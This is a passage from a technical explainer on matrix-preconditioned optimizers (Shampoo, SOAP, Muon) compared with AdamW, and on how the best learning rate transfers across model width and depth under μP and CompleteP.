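| AdamW | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 and 0 |
| Muon, computed exactly | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 |

Gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the strong direction as in the weak one. AdamW doesn't move in the weak direction at all, because that direction appears only in the difference between 5.05 and 4.95, which AdamW removes by rescaling all four entries to 1. AdamW does better when each direction corresponds to a single weight. For a diagonal gradient with entries 10 and 0.1, its update is the same as Muon's.

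### Shampoo

Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix before taking the step, usually to shorten the step where gradients have been large and lengthen it where they have been small. The full version of AdaGrad, an optimizer from 2011, flattens a layer's gradient into a vector $g$, sums $gg^\top$ over all steps so far into a matrix $H$, and moves the weights along $-H^{-1/2}g$. Each entry of $H$ measures how the gradients of two weights vary together. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, $H$ would have $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries and take up over a petabyte in 32-bit numbers. Adam needs far less memory because it keeps only a running average of the diagonal of $gg^\top$.

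Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, proposed a compromise between the two. For a matrix with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, Shampoo keeps a $p\times p$ matrix $S_L$ for the rows and a $q \times q$ matrix $S_R$ for the columns. The original version summed over all steps, and current implementations use running averages:

$$S_L \leftarrow \beta_2 S_L + (1-\beta_2)\,GG^\top, \qquad S_R \leftarrow \beta_2 S_R + (1-\beta_2)\,G^\top G,$$

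$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, S_L^{-1/4}\, G\, S_R^{-1/4}.$$

To take a power of $S_L$, we write it as $Q\Lambda Q^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds its eigenvalues. Then $S_L^{-1/4} = Q\Lambda^{-1/4}Q^\top$. Adding a small multiple of the identity to $S_L$ beforehand prevents division by zero. For the 4,096-wide layer, the two matrices together have 34 million entries. Multiplying the gradient by their inverse fourth roots, one on the left and one on the right, is equivalent to preconditioning the flattened gradient with one huge matrix, which the optimizer never has to build.

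The exponent 1/4 makes the update independent of the gradient's scale, as in Adam. $S_L$ and $S_R$ scale with the square of the gradient, so each inverse fourth root removes half a power of the gradient's size. Practitioners later got better results with 1/2. Morwani, Shapira and Vyas (2024), in *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*, offer a reason: the square of Shampoo's original approximation to $H$ is close to the best approximation that two small matrices can give. The exponent 1/2 removes two powers of the gradient's size instead of one, so the update needs a further factor to restore its size.

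Computing the inverse roots is the slowest part. The number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix's side length, and the standard eigenvalue algorithm is hard to parallelize on GPUs. *DASH* (Modoranu, Zmushko et al., 2026) reports that implementations typically recompute the roots only every 10 to 100 steps, which makes the optimizer faster but the updates worse.

Blocking reduces computation by cutting a weight matrix into square blocks and preconditioning each one separately. With blocks of side $k$ in an $n\times n$ matrix, the computation for the roots falls from about $n^3$ to $kn^2$. Blocks of 1,024 in a 4,096-wide matrix cut it to a quarter, but the optimizer then ignores correlations between blocks. Qiu and colleagues point out that Shampoo with the original exponents becomes Adam when the blocks shrink to single weights. Both averages then equal the average squared gradient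 $v$, so the update is $v^{-1/4}\,g\,v^{-1/4} = g/\sqrt{v}$. Modoranu and colleagues process many blocks at once and find the roots by repeated matrix multiplication, which makes the optimizer step up to 5.6 times as fast as in the earlier implementation.

Grafting takes the direction of the update from Shampoo and its length from another optimizer, usually Adam:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\|P_{\text{Adam}}\|_F\,\frac{P_{\text{Shampoo}}}{\|P_{\text{Shampoo}}\|_F}.$$

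Here $P$ is the update that each optimizer would make from the same gradients, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Grafting lets developers reuse a learning rate schedule tuned for Adam. It also adjusts the size of each layer's update at every step, even when the inverse roots are out of date. Modoranu and colleagues consider grafting mandatory for numerical stability.

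### SOAP

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*, started from an equivalence. In an idealized form, Shampoo with exponent 1/2 gives the same update as rotating the gradient into the eigenvectors of $S_L$ and $S_R$, running Adafactor there, and rotating back. Adafactor is a variant of Adam that saves memory by storing only row and column totals of the squared gradients. SOAP uses Adam itself in the rotated coordinates. With $\bar G$ for the momentum, and $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ for the eigenvectors, each step runs as follows:

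1. Rotate the gradient and the momentum: $G' = Q_L^\top G\, Q_R$ and $\bar G' = Q_L^\top \bar G\, Q_R$.
2. Update Adam's second moment $v$ as usual, but from the rotated gradient $G'$.
3. Divide as Adam does, $\bar G'/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, and rotate the result back with $Q_L$ and $Q_R^\top$ to get the update.
4. Update $S_L$ and $S_R$ as in Shampoo and, every few steps, refresh $Q_L$ and $Q_R$.

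In the 2×2 example, the rotated gradient is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. Adam turns both into 1, and rotating back gives the identity matrix, as with Muon.

SOAP refreshes its eigenvectors by multiplying the old ones by $S_L$ or $S_R$ and making the result orthogonal again with a QR decomposition, which is faster than computing eigenvectors from scratch. Between refreshes, Shampoo keeps its inverse roots fixed, while SOAP still updates its second moment at every step. Vyas and colleagues found that the two optimizers performed similarly when they refreshed at every step. With up to 100 steps between refreshes, both got worse, but SOAP did so much more slowly. A 2020 paper on Shampoo had already described an algorithm nearly identical to SOAP in an appendix and mentioned unpublished experiments in which it brought no improvement. Vyas and colleagues suspect that implementation details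 explain the difference in results.

Outdated eigenvectors can also destabilize training. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with very large batches using the public SOAP code, which refreshes the eigenvectors every ten steps and leaves out the newest gradient. A 621-million-parameter model had loss spikes but recovered, and an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Refreshing at every step with the current gradient included removed the problem. They also adopted a variant called KL-SOAP, which uses the inverse of each averaged matrix to update the other. This narrows the range of eigenvalues and so reduces rounding errors.

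### Muon

Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon in 2024. It stores only the momentum $\bar G$, without second moments. If $\bar G = U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon's update is approximately $UV^\top$, which is $\bar G$ with every nonzero singular value replaced by 1. This operation is called orthogonalization.

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be too slow. Muon instead uses the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix products and tolerates 16-bit arithmetic. It divides the momentum by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

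$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X.$$

Substituting $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ shows why this works. Since $XX^\top = U\Sigma^2U^\top$, the right-hand side equals $U(a\Sigma + b\Sigma^3 + c\Sigma^5)V^\top$. Each iteration leaves the directions alone and changes every singular value $s$ to $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. Muon's standard coefficients are $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, with five iterations. In the 2×2 example, the singular values after normalization are almost exactly 1 and 0.01:

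| Iteration | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.093 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.699 |

Both values end at 0.70 instead of 1 because Jordan and collaborators chose the coefficients for speed. A small singular value grows by a factor of about $a$ per iteration, so they made $a$ as large as they could while keeping the results roughly between 0.7 and 1.3. That spread didn't harm training in their experiments. With the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, both values would converge to exactly 1, but the weak direction would reach only 0.31 after five iterations.

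Five iterations multiply a tiny singular value by at most $3.4445^5 \approx 485$, so one that starts at 0.0001 ends at about 0.05, far from 1. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) study this failure in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* by measuring the singular values of momentum matrices during training. Khona and colleagues use 16 iterations of Polar Express, a refined version whose coefficients change from one iteration to the next. The approximation does little harm in theory, since Kim and Oh prove in *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz* that Muon with a few iterations converges at the same rate as with exact orthogonalization, up to a constant factor that quickly approaches 1 as iterations are added.

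The update also has to be scaled. The entries of $UV^\top$ have a root mean square of $1/\sqrt{\max(p,q)}$ when no singular value is zero, which is 0.016 for a 4,096-wide square matrix. Multiplying the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(p,q)}$, a common remedy, raises the root mean square to 0.2, a typical value for AdamW. (If gradients were pure noise, AdamW's updates would have a root mean square of $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$, or 0.23 at $\beta_1 = 0.9$.) PyTorch's built-in Muon offers this scaling as an option so that developers can reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay.

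Developers must also decide which weights to treat as one matrix. Transformers often store three attention matrices (query, key and value) as one block, and Muon's developers found it better to orthogonalize them separately. In a trillion-token run by Khona and colleagues, separating them lowered the loss early on but made no difference by the end.

### How the methods are related

Without running averages, Shampoo computes exactly the update that Muon approximates. If $S_L = GG^\top$ and $S_R = G^\top G$, and all singular values are positive, then

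$$(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^\top G)^{-1/4} = \left(U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top\right)\left(U\Sigma V^\top\right)\left(V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top\right) = UV^\top.$$

$U^\top U$, $V^\top V$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$ are all identity matrices. Muon applies the same operation to the momentum instead of the latest gradient. With an exponent of 1/2 instead of 1/4, the same calculation gives $U\Sigma^{-1}V^\top$, and the step in the weak direction of the 2×2 example is 100 times as large as the step in the strong one.

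When they use running averages, the methods respond differently to noise. Shampoo and SOAP take small steps in directions where the gradient is large but keeps changing sign, as AdamW does for individual weights. Muon keeps no record of past squared gradients, so it scales whatever remains of these directions in the momentum to the same size as every other direction.

Scion, which Pethick and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same orthogonalized updates for hidden layers but treats training as a search within a limited region. As Volkova and colleagues describe it, each update is a Frank-Wolfe step, which moves the weights a fraction of the way towards a point on the region's boundary. For a limit $\rho$ on the largest singular value,

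$$W \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,W - \gamma\rho\,UV^\top.$$

This has the same form as Muon with weight decay, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of each weight removed per step. Scion also lets developers choose a different norm for each kind of layer.

Like AdamW, Lion, found in 2023 by an automated search over programs, ignores matrix structure. It mixes the momentum with the latest gradient and keeps only the sign of each entry, so every weight moves by exactly $\eta$ apart from weight decay. In the 2×2 example, its update equals AdamW's.

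### Memory and arithmetic

The table compares what each optimizer stores for a weight matrix, apart from the weights and their gradient, and how many matrix products it computes per step. The Shampoo entries are for a version with momentum and Adam grafting.

| Optimizer | Stored numbers, $p\times q$ matrix | Stored numbers, 4,096 × 4,096 | Matrix products per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | $2pq$ | 34 million | none |
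| Lion | $pq$ | 17 million | none |
| Muon, Scion | $pq$ | 17 million | 15 |
| Shampoo | $2p^2+2q^2+2pq$ | 101 million | 4, plus inverse roots |
| SOAP | $2p^2+2q^2+2pq$ | 101 million | 8, plus refreshing eigenvectors |

Muon needs half as much memory as AdamW. SOAP needs three times as much as AdamW, or more if the matrix is far from square. Vyas and colleagues also tested a variant of SOAP that rotates only the shorter side of the matrix and uses Adafactor in place of Adam. This variant uses less memory than AdamW in standard transformers and still outperformed AdamW, though by less than full SOAP did.

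Muon runs five Newton-Schulz iterations with three matrix products each, 15 in total. For a $p \times q$ matrix whose shorter side is $p$, these products take at most $30p^2q$ operations. The forward and backward passes take $6pqM$ for a batch of $M$ tokens, so the overhead is at most $5p/M$. At width 4,096 with a batch of 4 million tokens, that is 0.5%. The overhead stays small only if the batch grows with the width. *Gram Newton-Schulz* tries to speed up the iteration because the time for a Muon step rises rapidly with model size. The overhead is also larger in mixture-of-experts models, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, an expert's share of a 4-million-token batch is 125,000 tokens. The overhead for an expert matrix with a shorter side of 2,048 is then 8%.

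SOAP needs fewer matrix products than Muon, but the standard code runs them in slower 32-bit arithmetic, and the QR decompositions take more time. Spreading the work over many GPUs reduces the added time. Shi and colleagues' version of Shampoo does this, and its training steps are at most 10% slower than those of an optimizer that works entry by entry.

### Why some weights stay on AdamW

In a typical Muon run, AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output layer and all parameters that aren't matrices, such as the scale factors in normalization layers. Muon has nothing to equalize in a vector because a vector has only one singular value.

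The embedding and output matrices are too large for Shampoo and SOAP to treat like other weight matrices. One side of each is as long as the vocabulary, and with 50,257 tokens, a single square matrix for that side would have 2.5 billion entries. SOAP therefore leaves the long side unrotated.

Muon could handle these layers with a moderate amount of computation, but its developers got better results with AdamW. The embedding result has a theoretical explanation. The largest singular value of an update limits how much the output can change for any mixture of inputs. An embedding table never receives a mixture, because each token looks up its own vector, so it makes more sense to limit the change to each vector separately. For the output layer, the developers had only experimental evidence.

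Muon can be unsuitable for other layers too. Khona and colleagues trained models with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention, and got about 0.1% lower loss when they used AdamW instead of Muon for the small convolution filters in those layers. In one set of runs, they also replaced AdamW with Lion for all the weights that Muon didn't update, which improved the loss and most test scores.

### Why equalizing directions might help

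Researchers have proposed several explanations for why orthogonalization helps, but none is settled. Jordan and collaborators speculate that directions that contribute little to the gradient still matter for learning, and that orthogonalization compensates for their small contribution.

Another explanation treats Muon as steepest descent under a limit on the largest singular value of the update. Among all updates within the limit, $-UV^\top$ gives the largest drop in loss predicted from the gradient alone. How much this helps depends on the number of weak directions. With a limit of 1, the predicted drop in the 2×2 example is 10.1 for Muon and 10.0 for gradient descent scaled to the same limit. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 0.1, the predicted drops are 110 and 11. But the prediction ignores curvature and treats the weak directions as real signal.

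A different argument is based on curvature. Gradient descent overshoots if its step is too long in a sharply curved direction, so the sharpest direction limits the learning rate and slows progress in flat directions. Dividing by gradient size evens out the progress if gradient statistics approximate curvature well, so that directions with large gradients are also the sharply curved ones. On this view, *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) describes Adam, Shampoo and SOAP as different approximations to one ideal preconditioner.

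*Modular Manifolds* (Bernstein, 2025) instead emphasizes that normalizing the singular values of an update fixes the update's size in advance. This size, relative to the weights, strongly affects the speed of learning.

The weakest directions may contain little but noise, which is a reason to doubt that amplifying them helps. Khona and colleagues warn that in 16-bit arithmetic the small singular values often represent rounding errors, which orthogonalization amplifies. In their test on a 30-billion-parameter model, however, exact orthogonalization gave a slightly lower loss than the Newton-Schulz approximation.

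Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by raising the singular values of the update to the power 1, 1/2, 1/4 or 0. In the 2×2 example, these powers leave the strong direction 100, 10, 3.2 and 1 times as large as the weak one. They point out that earlier comparisons of Muon with Adam often also changed the weight decay, how the learning rate was handled or the normalization inside attention, which made it hard to isolate the benefit of equalizing the directions.

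## How the best learning rate changes as a model gets wider and deeper

A learning rate tuned on a narrow network is usually too large for a wide one. The rule for adjusting it depends on the optimizer.

### Why updates add up with width

In a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, each output is a sum, $h_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, where the inputs $x_j$ are typically about 1 in size. The initial weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$. Giving the weights a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$ therefore keeps the typical size of the outputs near 1 at any width.

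The contributions of a weight update to a layer's output add up rather than cancel. For a single token with error signal $\delta$ at the layer's output, the gradient of $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$. Adam moves every weight by about $\eta$, in a direction that depends on the sign of $x_j$. If the same input appears again, all the terms $\Delta W_{ij}x_j$ in one output have the same sign, and the output moves by about $\eta\, d_{\text{in}}$. The change is proportional to $d_{\text{in}}$ for other inputs too, because the layer's input vectors for different tokens are correlated.

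At a fixed learning rate, increasing the width from 256 to 2,048 makes each Adam step change a layer's outputs 8 times as much, because the updates are correlated with the layer's inputs. If the terms summed in each output change were independent, the factor would be only $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this correlation "alignment" in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*.

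### The μP condition

Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed the maximal update parameterization, or μP, in 2021. It requires each training step to change each layer's output by an amount that doesn't depend on width. If the change grew with width, wide networks would become unstable, and if it shrank, their hidden layers would barely learn. Developers tune a base learning rate on a narrow model, then multiply it by a fixed power of the width for each layer of a wider model. MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and other open models used variants of μP.

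Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, showed that μP is equivalent to a condition on the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value:

$$\|W\|_2 \propto \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}}, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_2 \propto \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the complete step, including the learning rate. An input with entries near 1 has length $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, and an output change with entries near 1 has length $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}}$, so the update has to stretch the input by the ratio of the two. A matrix can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm. It stretches the layer's input by that full amount when the update comes from plain gradient descent on one example, because such an update has a single nonzero singular value, and the matching direction is the input itself.

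### Rules for each optimizer

The rules follow from a single step on one token, with gradient $G = \delta x^\top$. Without its running averages, Adam replaces each entry of $G$ by its sign. When the next input is $x'$, each output then changes by

$$\pm\,\eta\sum_j \mathrm{sign}(x_j)\,x'_j \;\propto\; \eta\, d_{\text{in}},$$

so $\eta$ must scale as $1/d_{\text{in}}$.

Muon divides the only nonzero singular value of $G$ by itself, which leaves $\delta x^\top/(\|\delta\|\|x\|)$. This gives an output change of

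$$\eta\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}\cdot\frac{x^\top x'}{\|x\|}.$$

Since $x^\top x'$ grows as $d_{\text{in}}$ and $\|x\|$ as $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, the change in the layer's output has a length proportional to $\eta\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$. The output has $d_{\text{out}}$ entries, so the typical change per entry is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}}}$. To keep this constant, $\eta$ must scale as $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$. The spectral condition gives the same scaling directly, because Muon's update has a spectral norm of about 1 before it is multiplied by the learning rate.

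The table applies both rules to an increase in width from 256 to 2,048. The vocabulary size stays the same, so only one dimension of the embedding and output matrices grows.

| Layer | Side that grows | Adam's learning rate | Muon's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | output | unchanged | 2.8 times as large |
| Hidden | both | 8 times smaller | unchanged |
| Output | input | 8 times smaller | 2.8 times smaller |

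When width grows from 256 to 2,048, an Adam learning rate of 0.004 for the hidden layers drops to 0.0005, while a Muon learning rate of 0.02 stays the same. In a Muon run, layers still trained with AdamW follow the Adam column.

Qiu and colleagues derived the rules for other matrix-preconditioned optimizers in the same way. Shampoo's rule matches Muon's when its exponent is 1/4 on each side, but with 1/2 the learning rate doesn't change with width. SOAP without blocking also follows Muon's rule. With blocks of a fixed side $b$, SOAP's learning rate scales as $b/d_{\text{in}}$, which is Adam's rule with a larger constant. A grafted update follows the rule of the optimizer that supplies its length, so Shampoo with Adam grafting needs a learning rate proportional to $1/d_{\text{in}}$.

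Blocking matters most for Shampoo with exponent 1/2. Its updates grow when the gradient shrinks, and the gradient's entries get smaller as the network widens. With a fixed block size, the learning rate must therefore fall as $1/(d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}})$, or 64-fold between widths 256 and 2,048.

The common practice of multiplying Muon's update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(p,q)}$ conflicts with the Muon rule. If the learning rate stays fixed, increasing the width from 256 to 2,048 makes the step in a hidden layer 2.8 times too large. If the learning rate follows Adam's $1/d_{\text{in}}$ rule, the step becomes 2.8 times too small. Qiu and colleagues tested both versions, and neither kept the best learning rate constant across widths. The factor worked for its developers, possibly because they increased batch size, training length and depth along with width, and took their learning rates from fitted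 power laws.

μP also changes some settings besides the learning rate. It gives the output layer's initial weights a standard deviation of $1/d$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, and divides attention scores by the size of each attention head instead of its square root. Adam's $\epsilon$ has to shrink with the gradient's entries, or it will eventually dominate the denominator and stall training. Everett and colleagues saw clear gains from correcting this and proposed Adam-atan2, a version of Adam with no $\epsilon$.

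### Tests from width 128 to 4,096

To test the rules, Qiu and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on 100 million tokens of web text. They found the best base learning rate at width 128 and used it for widths up to 4,096. A vocabulary of only 96 tokens let them run the full matrix optimizers on the embedding and output layers as well.

μP gave lower losses at large widths than an unscaled learning rate for every optimizer. For Muon and for Shampoo without grafting, the best base learning rate hardly moved, and Adam also transferred well. For Shampoo with Adam grafting it rose steadily with width. It also rose for AdaMuon, which applies Adam to Muon's output.

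Both of these optimizers rescale the update to a fixed root-mean-square size after equalizing its directions. With a root mean square of 1, the spectral norm is

$$\|U\|_2 = \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}{r}},$$

where $r$ is the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It measures how many directions contribute substantially to the update. The μP derivation assumes that $r$ stays small however wide the network is. This holds early in training, but later $r$ grows nearly in proportion to width, because equalizing the directions strengthens the weak ones. At width 2,048, an update with $r = 1$ has a spectral norm of 2,048, and the $1/d_{\text{in}}$ rule brings it to 1. If all 2,048 directions were equally strong, the spectral norm would be 45 and the same rule would bring it to 0.02. A learning rate that suits the early steps is then far too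 small for the rest of the run. Adam escapes the problem because its updates keep a low stable rank.

SOAP without blocking failed even at the start of training, when the change that one step made to the last layer's features already depended on width after ten steps. The theory assumes an infinitely wide network, in which the rotated gradient has only a few nonzero entries. With realistic widths and large batches, it has many tiny ones as well, and SOAP's Adam step enlarges them to nearly the same size as the rest. Qiu and colleagues tried two other formulas for the size of SOAP's update, one based on a random matrix and one on Adam, but neither gave good transfer.

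Blocking fixes both failures. With blocks of side 128 at every width, widening the network adds more blocks but doesn't enlarge the matrices the optimizer works on. The best learning rate became stable for SOAP and for Shampoo with grafting. Spectral normalization fixes the failures more directly by measuring the spectral norm of the update $U$ and rescaling the update so that this norm equals $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$. The optimizer keeps an estimate $v$ of the strongest input direction and computes $y = Uv$, whose length estimates the spectral norm. It then uses $U^\top y$, scaled to length 1, as the next $v$. This takes two matrix-vector products per layer and step, which is negligible next to the optimizer's other computation.

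The width tests lasted only about 1,500 steps and used no weight decay, so Qiu and colleagues also trained models of width 256 to 2,048 on 20 tokens per parameter. The best learning rate at width 256 was still close to optimal at 2,048 under μP, but much too high without it. Spectral normalization gave slightly lower losses and made the exact learning rate less important. In runs of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the advantage of Muon, SOAP and Shampoo over AdamW shrank quickly when the learning rate and weight decay were not scaled with model size.

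### Depth

Almost all transformers are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running vector $h$ instead of replacing it. With $L$ now standing for the number of layers, depth rules usually take the form

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha}F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Without the multiplier ($\alpha = 0$), doubling the number of layers doubles the number of changes that each step adds to $h$. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) reported that μP alone stops working at large depths, and that $\alpha = 1/2$ made the learning rate transfer across depth in image classifiers. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, a 2026 study of vision models, a learning rate tuned on a 12-layer network carried over to wider 12-layer networks but not to a much deeper one.

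Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared $\alpha = 1/2$ with $\alpha = 1$ on language models. Their argument for $\alpha = 1$ uses a block with two weights, $F(h) = w_2w_1h$. Changing the weights by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ changes the block's contribution by

$$L^{-\alpha}\left(w_2\Delta_1 + w_1\Delta_2 + \Delta_1\Delta_2\right)h.$$

With $L$ blocks, each should contribute a change of order $1/L$, so the weight changes must scale as $L^{\alpha-1}$. The product term $\Delta_1\Delta_2$ then scales as $L^{\alpha-1}$ relative to the other two terms. Its share is the same at every depth when $\alpha = 1$, but falls as $1/\sqrt L$ when $\alpha = 1/2$, a factor of 8 between 2 and 128 layers. In that case, deep networks respond to training almost as if each block were linear in its weights, which researchers call lazy learning. A learning rate tuned on a shallow network then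 no longer suits them.

The $\alpha = 1$ version is called CompleteP. It needs no depth correction to Adam's learning rate, because the multiplier alone scales each block's contribution by $1/L$. Dey and colleagues, who named it, trained AdamW models with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens, and only under CompleteP did the best learning rate and initialization scale stay the same as depth changed. At 20 tokens per parameter, the loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses.

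The largest models tested had about 1.9 billion parameters. At the best shape, with 32 layers, CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less compute, and with 179 layers it saved 34.4%. These percentages are rough because they come from a scaling law fitted to three points, but the losses differ clearly. CompleteP reached 2.286 against μP's 2.302 at 32 layers, and 2.330 against 2.386 at 179. The version with $\alpha = 1/2$ did worse than plain μP at both depths.

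*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) partly explains the disagreement over $\alpha$. According to its theory, $\alpha = 1/2$ is right when a block contains one weight matrix, and $\alpha = 1$ when it contains two or more, as in transformers. This fits the two-weight example, since a block with one weight has no product term to lose. In the paper's tests with two Muon variants, the best learning rate did not change with depth under CompleteP-style scaling but increased with depth under $\alpha = 1/2$. The theory doesn't explain why $\alpha = 1/2$ also transferred in the 2023 tests on vision transformers, which have several matrices per block.

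Qiu and colleagues extended CompleteP to matrix-preconditioned optimizers. CompleteP's multiplier makes the gradients inside each block $L$ times smaller, but Muon and SOAP normalize this away, so their learning rates don't change with depth. Shampoo's learning rate doesn't change either with exponent 1/4, but with exponent 1/2 it must be proportional to $1/L$. They found the best learning rate on a 3-layer transformer of width 128 and used it for up to 192 layers. For every optimizer, the scaled version gave consistently lower losses than the unscaled one, although the unscaled version's best learning rate moved less with depth than it had with width.

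### Which parts of μP matter

Everett and colleagues tested μP against three other parameterizations, each a set of rules for initialization, fixed multipliers and learning rates. They trained tens of thousands of transformers with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters, all for 50,000 steps and without weight decay. With a suitable learning rate for each type of layer, the best base learning rate also transferred across widths under the other parameterizations. For Adam, it scaled as width to the power −0.05 under the standard parameterization and −0.06 under μP. An exponent of −0.06 lowers the best base rate by only a quarter over the 128-fold range of widths.

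The standard parameterization also gave better models. At 26.8 billion parameters, its loss was 2.572, compared with 2.599 for μP with the same learning rate rules and equally careful tuning. The difference is 1%, equivalent to roughly 20% of compute at a scaling exponent of 0.05. An earlier comparison by μP's developers favored μP, but only the μP model in that comparison had separate learning rates for each type of layer.

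This result counts against μP's special treatment of the output layer more than against its learning rates. The winning version of the standard parameterization still divides Adam's learning rate by the width in hidden and output layers and keeps it constant for embeddings. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They tried all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard set-up that divides every layer's learning rate by the width. Almost all of μP's advantage came from the embedding layer's learning rate. An embedding lookup doesn't sum over the width, so dividing the learning rate by the width only makes the layer learn more slowly. Raising the embedding learning rate removed the instabilities and made the standard set-up transfer about as well as μP.

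A more basic objection is that μP's account of alignment fails during most of training. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how much each update changes a layer's outputs relative to their current size:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W X\|}{\|WX\|} = \frac{a_{\Delta W}}{a_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}, \qquad a_W = \frac{\|WX\|}{\|W\|\,\|X\|},$$

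where $X$ holds the layer's inputs for a whole batch, the norms are Frobenius norms, and $a_{\Delta W}$ has the same form as $a_W$. μP assumes that the ratio $a_{\Delta W}/a_W$ grows as the square root of the width, so relative updates must shrink by the same factor. In Llama-style models the ratio did depend on width at first, but it soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks need relative updates of the same size.

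Large batches help explain the change. Each token's own contribution to an update is fully aligned with that token, as μP assumes, but the contributions of other tokens in the batch interfere. If gradients are uncorrelated, the interference is about $\sqrt{M/d}$ times as strong as the aligned part, where $M$ is the number of tokens per batch and $d$ is the model's width. With a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, this is a factor of about 23. Gradients are highly correlated at the start of training and less so later, so μP's assumption holds only briefly.

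Weight decay corrects the mismatch. Under AdamW, each weight matrix settles at a size where decay balances the updates, and the relative update is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If μP divides $\eta$ by 8 and $\lambda$ stays the same, relative updates in the wider network end up 2.8 times smaller. Independent weight decay keeps $\eta\lambda$ fixed, so relative updates match across widths. In 20-billion-token runs on models with up to a billion parameters, Kosson and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay but poorly with ordinary weight decay.

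On this account, μP's smaller learning rate matters mainly at the start of training, as an extra warmup. Kosson and colleagues removed μP's scaling and instead multiplied the learning rate by a warmup factor that rises exponentially from $1/m$ to 1, where $m$ is the ratio of the widths. This warmup could restore good transfer, though it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A linear warmup over half the run didn't work. They consider μP with independent weight decay a sound practical choice, so the dispute is mostly about why it works.

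Their experiments cover only AdamW, and Muon may avoid the conflict. For a square hidden layer of width $d$, the Frobenius norms of the initial weights and of a fully orthogonalized update both grow as $\sqrt d$. With a constant learning rate, the initial relative update is therefore the same at every width, so weight decay has no reduction to undo later.

### Where the width rules run out

μP's derivation holds the number of training steps fixed while the width grows, but compute-optimal training gives larger models more tokens. Everett and colleagues found that the learning rate then probably has to fall faster with width than in their 50,000-step runs. Qiu and colleagues read these results as evidence that μP can considerably overshoot the best learning rate. They recommend fitting a power-law correction on top of μP when the width changes by more than a factor of ten.

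Their own runs showed a milder version of the problem, with the best learning rate drifting slowly downward between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Halving or doubling the μP value never lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, which is the difference between identical runs. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) separated the effect of width from the effect of run length in mixture-of-experts models. Dividing the experts' learning rate by the width while leaving the router's unchanged kept the best peak learning rate the same across widths, but the best peak was still lower for longer runs.

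## How the best learning rate moves with model size and training length

Instead of deriving the best learning rate from theory, as μP does, researchers can measure it in many small runs and extrapolate. They choose several model sizes $N$ and training lengths $D$, and for each pair they train models with a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. They then fit a power law to the learning rates that gave the lowest final loss:

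$$\eta^* = k\,N^{a}D^{b}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a linear regression for $\log k$, $a$ and $b$.

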